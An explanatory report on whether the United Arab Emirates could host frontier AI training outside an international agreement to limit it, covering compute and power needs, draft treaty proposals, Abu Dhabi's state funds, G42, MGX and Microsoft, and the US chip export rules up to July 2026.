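# The United Arab Emirates as a possible host for frontier AI training outside an international agreement

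## What does it mean to host frontier AI training outside an agreement?

Frontier training means building an AI model at or near the largest scale of its time. Companies in the United States and China do almost all of it. Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals for international agreements to cap or supervise such training, which raise the question of what happens in countries that do not sign. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) often comes up as a possible host for training outside an agreement. It has capital, energy, plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus and American permission to buy advanced chips.

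The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the southern shore of the Persian Gulf, formed in 1971. Each emirate has its own ruling family and controls its own oil and gas. Abu Dhabi dominates the federation. It has most of the land and nearly all of the oil, its ruler has always served as federal president, and its state funds invest the oil income at home and abroad. A few people in Abu Dhabi decide on projects the size of a national AI campus. Dubai's economy depends mainly on trade, property, tourism and finance. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners. Iran lies across the Gulf, and American forces have used Al Dhafra air base, outside the city of Abu Dhabi, for decades.

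### What frontier training needs

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model huge amounts of text or other data, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly. The amount of computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and that the computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

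No small set of chips can do that much arithmetic in a useful time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, illustrates this with Nvidia's H100, the field's standard chip for comparisons. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take a thousand years. A hundred thousand H100s could do it in about two months, but only if they worked as one machine, which makes the network between them important. Each chip computes its share of a correction to the weights, and the chips must pool their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle.

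Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure includes only the run's share of the hardware's working life, but whoever builds the cluster has to buy all the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity.

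Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff were the largest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the total. Cheap Gulf power would therefore save a developer little. But a developer also needs enough power in one place. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run at more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city uses, and according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Belfield (2025), writing in 2024, projected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a run of 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and drawing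 five gigawatts. The campus in Abu Dhabi has the same planned capacity.

Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Technicians have to be on site, but researchers can start and steer a training run from another continent. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A run then takes months, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep it to about nine months at most.

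Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to other machines and run the model to answer users, which is called inference. Each request occupies a small group of chips, and separate groups can serve different users without exchanging data. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training requires much more bandwidth between chips than inference does. Inspectors could in principle fit a data center with slow cables so that it could serve models but not train them. If the internal network is fast enough, the same chips can do either job, so even when a government or company announces a data center "for inference", the owners can later use it for training.

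### Six roles in one data center

Hosting frontier AI training involves at least six roles, and a different party can fill each one: the state where the data center is located, the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the operator who runs the machines and decides who may log in, the developer who designs and trains the model, and the supplier of the chips.

The location, ownership, operation and use of a data center can each involve a different country. Suppose a data center stands outside Nairobi. A Norwegian pension fund owns the building, and a leasing company in Singapore owns the chips inside it. A French cloud company operates the site and rents all of it to a Canadian developer, which is training a large model. An American firm designed the chips and sells the replacements.

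| Role | Country | What its government could do about the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Kenya | Cut the power, or send in police or inspectors |
| Owner of the building | Norway | Press the fund to sell or to end the lease |
| Owner of the chips | Singapore | Order the leasing company to recall its hardware |
| Operator | France | Order the cloud company to lock the customer out |
| Developer | Canada | Forbid the company to train the model anywhere |
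| Chip supplier | United States | Refuse licenses for more chips |

Some of these powers can be used much faster than others. The French operator could close the developer's account from Paris in minutes. An American refusal would have little effect on a run already under way, but it would deprive the next one of resources. Kenya has the most physical power of the six and could seize the hall at short notice, but it would then have many chips and neither the staff nor the code to continue the work.

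More than one state can claim legal authority over a data center. A state can claim authority over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own companies wherever they work (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, points out that the operator often comes from a different country than the one where the data center stands. The operator's home state can then claim authority over the data center through the company. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it.

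Now suppose that five of the six countries join an agreement to limit training and Kenya stays out. The hardware would be in a country outside the agreement, but each of the other five governments would still have some way to stop or hinder the run. If Kenyan companies instead owned the building and the chips, operated the site and developed the model, the American supplier would be the only foreign party left, and its leverage would shrink as it delivered more chips. A data center's location is therefore weak evidence of who controls it. In the UAE, several parties hold these roles, including the Abu Dhabi companies G42 and MGX and the American company Microsoft.

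*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses "host" in another sense, counting a country as host to a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model at frontier scale. By that standard, the UAE would still host no frontier developer if an American company trained the world's largest model in Abu Dhabi. From here on, "host state" means the state where the hardware is located, because that state matters first for a treaty that tries to control hardware.

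### What an agreement would be

An agreement here means a binding arrangement among states that limits or supervises frontier training. None is in force, and governments are still only calling for common rules. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the United Kingdom would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection from misuse. None of them caps the size of training runs.

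Proposals for such a ceiling differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the field and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed and strictest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Parties would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities monitored by inspectors. The 10^24 limit is far below current practice. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took three times as much. Under the assumptions of the H100 example, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in under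 three hours.

So a non-party could violate the spirit of this treaty by training a model that the parties have forbidden themselves to train, even in a data center much too small to compete at today's frontier. Many countries that own a few thousand good chips could do this. Training a model that rivals the best existing ones is harder and takes the chips, money and power described above. Unlike most non-parties, the UAE is a candidate for this harder task.

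Belfield's proposal is milder and draws the line elsewhere. His "Secure Chips Agreement" borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states may import nuclear material if they accept safeguards. Only countries that regulate frontier training and submit to an international agency could keep buying the most advanced chips. He uses a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, below which nobody would need permission, and expects it to rise over time.

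### Why drafters worry about non-parties

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to reach every country, because if only the leaders stop, whoever is next will overtake them. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. They fear superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, which they believe could kill everyone no matter who builds it. A reader who doubts that may still accept the narrower point that parties to an agreement will not hold back for long while an outsider catches up.

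In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke writes that every state able to host frontier training would likely sign, but he also tests his proposed agreement against a more pessimistic case where one does not. In that case, a non-party that had lagged far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data center. By Finke's account, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took four months, so he recommends that parties be able to withdraw on four months' notice. The short notice lets them keep their lead, but it also means that one construction site abroad could cause the agreement to collapse. MIRI's draft would require twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

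Belfield is concerned about free riders. He warns of a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, where developers could escape the rules that bind their competitors. He also names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that import large numbers of chips, lack effective rules for frontier AI, and might resent a limit on their chip supply.

Both proposals would respond by restricting the supply of chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, parties would generally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent computing power inside party states, under monitoring. The draft also allows harsher measures, up to military force as a last resort. Belfield argues that withholding new chips is enough to keep an outsider from the frontier, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years.

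That argument holds only while the frontier keeps advancing. It would under Belfield's scheme, because the parties go on training under supervision. If training were halted instead, chips delivered before the treaty would keep much of their value for as long as they worked. They might even become more valuable as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that pace continued outside the treaty for four years, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take roughly an eightieth of the original computation. The draft would ban parties from doing the research behind such gains, but the ban would not apply to a non-party's own laboratories. For the UAE, the chips that arrive before any agreement therefore matter at least as much as those it could buy afterwards.

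A country could also be outside the agreement without having refused to join. MIRI expects the United States and China to sign first and others to join later, so for a time nearly every country would be a non-party.

### The tests

Seven tests determine whether the UAE could host frontier training outside an agreement, and whether it would. Some matter more than others. The UAE could not host training without chips, whereas weak security might only deter developers.

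- Capital: can the country pay for a cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars, and keep paying as the frontier grows?
- Permission to buy chips: will the United States go on licensing them, and on what conditions?
- Computing capacity: are there enough chips, on a fast enough network in one place, to train a frontier model as well as run one?
- Electricity: can the site draw the power it needs, without interruption, for months?
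- Control: who can start a run, and who can stop it from abroad?
- Security: can the operator protect the buildings from attack and the model weights from theft?
- Motive: would the UAE's rulers gain enough from staying outside an agreement to accept what it would cost them with Washington and Beijing?

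## Who owns and pays for AI computing in the UAE?

Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, stand out among the owners of AI computing in the UAE. Microsoft has data centers there with its own chips, and G42 is building much larger sites, including the five-gigawatt campus. Abu Dhabi state money backs both G42 and MGX, an investment firm with shares in several of the American companies that train frontier models.

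### G42 and Microsoft

G42, founded in 2018, sells cloud computing and AI services to governments, banks, hospitals and energy companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) opens with this connection. He also chairs MGX and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the largest of the state funds. If G42 had to decide whether to let a developer start a very large training run, the national security adviser would in effect make the decision.

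G42 is private and does not publish a breakdown of its shareholders. Its investors include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Its executives have also explored selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 has subsidiaries for most stages of AI computing. Khazna builds data centers, Core42 runs the cloud service, and Inception42 sells AI products to businesses and government. G42 could therefore own and operate a data center and its chips without an outside partner. It has also developed models, such as Jais, which works in Arabic, though none at the frontier. Foreign companies are hardest to replace as frontier developers and chip suppliers.

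Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion, that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that the Biden administration welcomed the deal because it pushed the Chinese supplier Huawei out of G42.

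Microsoft's stake in G42 comes with a contract between the two companies called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The American and Emirati governments advised on the text, and Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress. The agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the machines. According to The Next Web, it also gives Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. These terms probably matter more than the stake for controlling training, because customer checks and audits could reveal an unapproved developer, while Microsoft's one board member can be outvoted.

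Microsoft has since spent far more on its own operations in the UAE than on its G42 shares. In November 2025, it said it would spend a total of $15.2 billion in the country from 2023 to 2029, and stressed that it was not raising this money there. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025, of which $1.5 billion went on the G42 stake, more than $4.6 billion on data centers and more than $1.2 billion on running costs. It planned to spend another $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029, including more than $5.5 billion on data centers.

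Microsoft counts its chips in the UAE in units of the A100, an Nvidia model from 2020. Licenses from the Biden administration let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, and licenses approved in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more, as newer and much faster chips. An H100 does about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, so the total of 81,900 equals roughly 26,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power at Amazon's site in Indiana, but 26,000 H100s in a single network would still pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about eleven hours. But Microsoft has spread its chips over several data centers and uses them to run finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

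### MGX

Abu Dhabi's government announced MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The idea dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, and MGX now aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

Abu Dhabi's older funds mostly invest the emirate's own money, but MGX also raises money from others. Its first fund closed in the summer of 2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion above target, and drew interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026). The investors include pension funds, and MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Chinese report on its fundraising that cites Bloomberg (Bu Shuqing,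 2026). Outside money gives MGX more to invest but also limits what it can fund, because a pension fund from a country that had joined an agreement could hardly finance a training run that the agreement forbade.

MGX has invested in three competing AI developers. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX co-led a $30 billion financing round for Anthropic, took part in a later $65 billion round and added to its stake when the company went public in November 2026. MGX had a paper profit of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares on the first day of trading. It also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI.

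MGX has done much of its data center spending abroad. It joined BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and an investment partnership for AI infrastructure in buying Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for roughly $40 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and the buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX's first fund has also invested in the North American business of Vantage Data Centers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. In France, MGX plans up to three gigawatts of computing with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will have priority access. The first fund also holds a stake in Khazna, so some of its money goes into data centers in the UAE.

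In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. Its foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule. All the Gulf's sovereign funds, including those of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, are on course to invest $136 billion in 2026, with nearly half of their money going to the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*. The Emirati funds therefore cannot be meeting the pledge alone. Either the pledge also counts private companies, borrowed money and purchases of American goods, or Al Zeyoudi was referring more to announcements than to payments.

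Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's customer as well as its investor. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed there on November 2, 2026. One uses OpenAI's models to help officials check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports. Another helps Mubadala analyze investments, and in a third, Inception42 will spend five years bringing the models to government, businesses and schools. The permit project runs on chips inside the UAE, but it uses them for inference rather than training. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), Gulf funds were reportedly discussing at the time taking part in a new $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

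### Could Abu Dhabi pay for a frontier cluster by itself?

Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, reportedly costs $30 billion. That is plausible if the figure includes chips, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center in Indiana costs about $32 billion per gigawatt. Five gigawatts at the same price would cost $150 billion.

Abu Dhabi has three large state funds, with about $1.8 trillion in total. ADIA manages about $1.1 trillion, and L'imad, which absorbed another state investor early in 2026, has roughly $300 billion, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. Mubadala reported $385 billion for 2025.

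None of the three funds gives a simple figure for yearly income, but their long-run returns allow an estimate. Aletihad (2026) reported from ADIA's annual review that the fund earned an average of 6.6 percent a year over 20 years and 7.2 percent over 30. That is $73 billion to $79 billion in an average year on $1.1 trillion. Mubadala averaged 10.3 percent over ten years and 10.7 percent over five, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, or about $40 billion a year at its present size. The total for ADIA and Mubadala, leaving out L'imad, is $112 billion to $120 billion a year.

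| Compared with | Amount | 1 gigawatt ($30bn) | 5 gigawatts ($150bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad | $1,785bn | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| Average yearly return of ADIA and Mubadala (estimate) | $112–120bn | 25–27% | 125–134% |
| Mubadala's new investments in 2025 | $39bn | 77% | 385% |
| MGX's first fund | $49bn | 61% | 306% |

Abu Dhabi could therefore buy the first gigawatt with about three months of its funds' average returns, and the whole campus with 15 or 16 months of them. Replacing everything on the campus, even the buildings, every five years to stay at the frontier would cost $30 billion a year, about a quarter of those returns. If newer chips doubled the price of a gigawatt, that share would rise to about half.

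Much of these returns comes from increases in the value of assets the funds still own, and the funds reinvest the cash they take out. Mubadala received $38 billion in proceeds in 2025 and put $39 billion into new investments. To pay for a cluster, a fund would therefore have to sell assets, borrow, or drop other plans. Five gigawatts is too expensive for MGX alone, which would need 15 years to pay for it at $10 billion a year.

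Abu Dhabi would not normally bear the whole cost for long, because developers rent the machines and their rent repays the owner's investment. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and its partners on this basis. An international agreement could end that income, because American developers would have to leave if their government joined and forbade them to train abroad. The state funds could cover the cost of one idle or half-idle gigawatt without much trouble. They could probably cover five as well, but the rulers would then be paying for a national project with no prospect of a commercial return.

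### The Iran war and the state funds

Iran attacked the UAE for weeks during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, but the attacks have not stopped Abu Dhabi's funds from investing. Gulf funds put $53.9 billion into 108 deals in the first half of the year, led by Mubadala with $15.2 billion, according to Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. Mubadala's total had reached $26.2 billion by early October. Rahman (2026) reported in *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus* that the fund intends to keep investing $39 billion a year, with more of it going to China, India, Japan and South Korea.

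The forecast of $136 billion for all Gulf funds in 2026 would make it their second-busiest year on record. To reach it, they would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first, so the final figure may be lower. One sign of strain was that an Abu Dhabi fund reportedly sold several billion dollars' worth of American shares in May, though a fund of that size also sells shares in peacetime.

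In June the UAE agreed to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, according to four sources cited in *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say* (Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar, 2026). Releasing frozen money costs the UAE far less than spending its own, so the agreement did little to weaken the funds, but it showed that the UAE was willing to give up leverage to stop the attacks.

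The war has also created new demands on Abu Dhabi's money. L'imad plans to invest billions in port infrastructure outside the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. AGSI sees a trend toward domestic investment that began before the war, but calls it far from clear-cut. A shift toward domestic investment could help the AI campus or force it to compete with ports, railways and defense for funds.

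ADIA is the hardest fund to redirect, because it has virtually no investments at home. Without ADIA, Abu Dhabi would have to rely on Mubadala and L'imad, which together have about $685 billion. Building one gigawatt would take 4 percent of that and five gigawatts would take 22 percent, but much of the money is invested in companies and infrastructure that would take time to sell. Abu Dhabi can still afford to build frontier-scale computing after the war, but to pay for the full campus quickly, without tenants or lenders, it would have to use ADIA in a way it has not done before.

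### Does capital buy influence over where training happens?

Abu Dhabi helps fund frontier AI, and as an investor it would likely have some say over where the work takes place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took that possibility seriously in a July 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would enrich "dictators", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it.

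In the memo, Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments a hold on the AI supply chain. He wanted a narrow, purely financial investment that left Anthropic in control, according to The American Bazaar. But he worried that the hope of more money in later rounds would give the investors soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions, and to refuse if the investors asked for more.

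Critics mostly attacked the ethics of the plan. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the human-rights principles in Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal. Amodei's own worry about later rounds is the more useful objection here, and it can be partly tested against events since then.

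MGX later invested in Anthropic several times. After the $65 billion round, MGX said the money would expand computing capacity for Claude but, by Varghese's account, did not say where. MGX's bargaining position has since weakened. Shortly before Anthropic went public, investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as were on offer, and a company with that many willing buyers can refuse conditions from any one of them. MGX's stake is also small. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and a profit of $20 billion is little more than 1 percent of that.

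OpenAI better supports the view that capital attracts training. MGX invested early, and OpenAI later chose Abu Dhabi for one of its largest sites outside the United States. OpenAI is still a private company seeking tens of billions of dollars, which gives its investors more bargaining power. But the investment may not have been the reason for the choice, because Abu Dhabi also offered land, power and a builder. A shareholder with a few percent of the company can ask for a cluster in its own country, but the project also needed chips that only the US government could license for export.

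Emirati money might influence Washington instead. In July 2026 the Commerce Department said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the decision corrupt. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to President Trump's family. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had also bought 49 percent of World Liberty. The department cited the UAE's defense partnership and its support in the Iran war as reasons for the decision, and nothing in the rule shows that the crypto deals played a part. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had rejected a similar charge in February, saying that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway.

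Even on Warren's reading, the UAE has paid for access that Washington can withdraw. The Next Web makes this point about G42, which had only temporary permission to buy chips despite its American shareholders and a $1.4 trillion national pledge.

An agreement would further reduce Abu Dhabi's influence as an investor, because no minority shareholder could release Anthropic or OpenAI from an American ban on training abroad. Its money would be more useful for building its own cluster and hiring researchers from companies that had to stop training. But its foreign investments would then become a weakness, because other governments could freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and the UAE has just used frozen money in its own dealings with Iran. Nearly all of ADIA's $1.1 trillion is invested abroad, much of it in countries that would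 probably join the agreement.

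## On what terms does the United States let the UAE have advanced chips?

Since July 2026, the UAE government and ten named companies have been allowed to import advanced American AI chips into the country without a license. Eight of the companies are American. The other two are G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, whose permission expires on April 6, 2027. Any other company in the UAE still needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports, sets these terms and has changed them repeatedly since 2023.

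### From the first license requirement to the framework of May 2025

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups according to how far it trusts them with particular kinds of goods. For years the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles; neither group concerned AI. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese buyers from going through third countries. It used the existing groups to choose which countries to cover and included D:4, so sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE began to require a license. The limits frustrated the Emirati government, and by April 2025 *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) was warning the new Trump administration about Emirati efforts to win more chips.

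In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. According to *American National Security for Sale*, by Senate Banking Democrats, first-tier countries could buy advanced chips without limit, second-tier countries could buy up to a cap, and third-tier countries could buy none. The UAE was in the second tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, before companies had to comply with it. This spared the UAE a cap but left the older license requirement in place, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

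President Trump visited the Gulf that same week, and the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. It reportedly allows the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), citing people familiar with the talks, gave 2027 as the final year, which would bring the total to about 1.5 million chips. Senate Banking Democrats describe a five-year plan, which would bring it to about 2.5 million. In both accounts, G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year. Fortune reported that the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

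BIS still had to license any exports, because the framework did not itself authorize them. The framework's details remain hard to check. In an August 2026 letter, two House Democrats were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

### A year of waiting

The chips did not follow quickly. Officials in Washington feared that China could gain access to the technology and were unsure whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoun, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. They dealt with American companies first, granting Microsoft licenses in September 2025 and approving exports worth billions of dollars to Oracle and others in the UAE in October. G42 was left out, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 replied that its safeguards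 were good enough for it to own the most advanced chips as well as house them.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received the same allowance that day. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security, the department reportedly gave its approval only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment pledges.

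The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approval as a precedent for later deals. In a statement carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 described it as the move from planning to deployment. The approval was a small start relative to the framework, covering 35 percent of the chips G42 had hoped to receive in a single year. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, a tenth of the planned size of Stargate UAE.

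Deliveries took almost six months more to begin. At a meeting in March 2026, American officials repeated their commitment to "continued UAE access" to chips, with "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). A first shipment of Nvidia chips arrived on May 8, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said at the time that his country was "all in on American tech".

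A year after the framework, G42 had a first batch of unknown size. The reported ceiling of 500,000 chips reflects what the two governments were willing to agree to in principle, and is a poor guide to how much computing power the UAE actually has.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS then issued a rule that replaced slow case-by-case licensing for a short list of buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, appeared in the Federal Register on July 14, 2026, and took effect as of July 10. It moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes Britain, Australia, South Korea and other close partners.

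For most buyers in the other A:5 countries, such as Britain, BIS does not enforce any license requirement on AI chips. Moving the UAE into A:5 would have had the same effect there, so BIS wrote an exception that keeps the requirement. Chips can be shipped to the UAE without a license only if the "ultimate consignee" (the party that finally receives them) and every end user are on the list of approved entities in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

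| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review license applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
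| Other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is an exception that lets exporters send certain military, space and industrial goods to trusted countries without a license if they meet its conditions and keep records. It is separate from the permission for chips, though accounts of the rule have often confused the two. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes reports that the UAE no longer needs licenses, arguing that BIS has only widened access to exceptions. That is right for goods under STA. For chips, Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) is closer to the text, since approved buyers need neither a license nor an exception. As a result, G42 may still need a license for the thermal cameras that guard a data center but not for the chips inside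 it.

The entry for government agencies has received less attention than G42's, although, unlike G42's, it has no expiry date. It does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. A ministry could not order chips on G42's behalf, because G42 would then be an end user. But a ministry that received the chips and ran the machines itself would meet the terms, even after G42's permission had ended. This entry may be the most useful part of the rule for training outside an agreement, provided that the government could find the staff to run a large cluster without G42.

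Anthropic is not in the American group, even though MGX is one of its investors. To put its own chips in the UAE, Anthropic would have to apply for a place on the list or for a license. The eight companies on the list can bring in chips for as long as the rule stands.

MGX's position is less secure than G42's because it has to apply for licenses, and the promise of favorable treatment is a single sentence in the rule's introduction that BIS did not carry over into the regulations. It is more secure in that the promise has no end date. MGX may not need many licenses anyway. The conditions on chips concern who receives and uses them, so a fund like MGX could apparently pay for hardware that goes to an approved company.

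The rule does not cap the number of chips or distinguish between training and inference. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the system as approval of specific entities. Its main limit is that BIS has judged the buyers but largely left them to decide how to use the chips. Some restrictions on use remain, because Part 744 of the regulations, which covers weapons programs and blacklisted companies among other things, still applies to everyone on the list.

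Just Security argues that the security conditions of the November 2025 approval, including limits on remote access from China, have lapsed for later shipments because BIS had imposed them through licenses that approved buyers no longer need. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. The company said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 may well keep its safeguards, and its contract with Microsoft still binds it to American standards. But BIS has given up its simplest means of enforcing conditions, which was to refuse the next license.

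### What happens on April 6, 2027?

G42's and Core42's permission lasts 270 days. Under a note to the rule's list, it "shall automatically expire" on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, the two companies will have to apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

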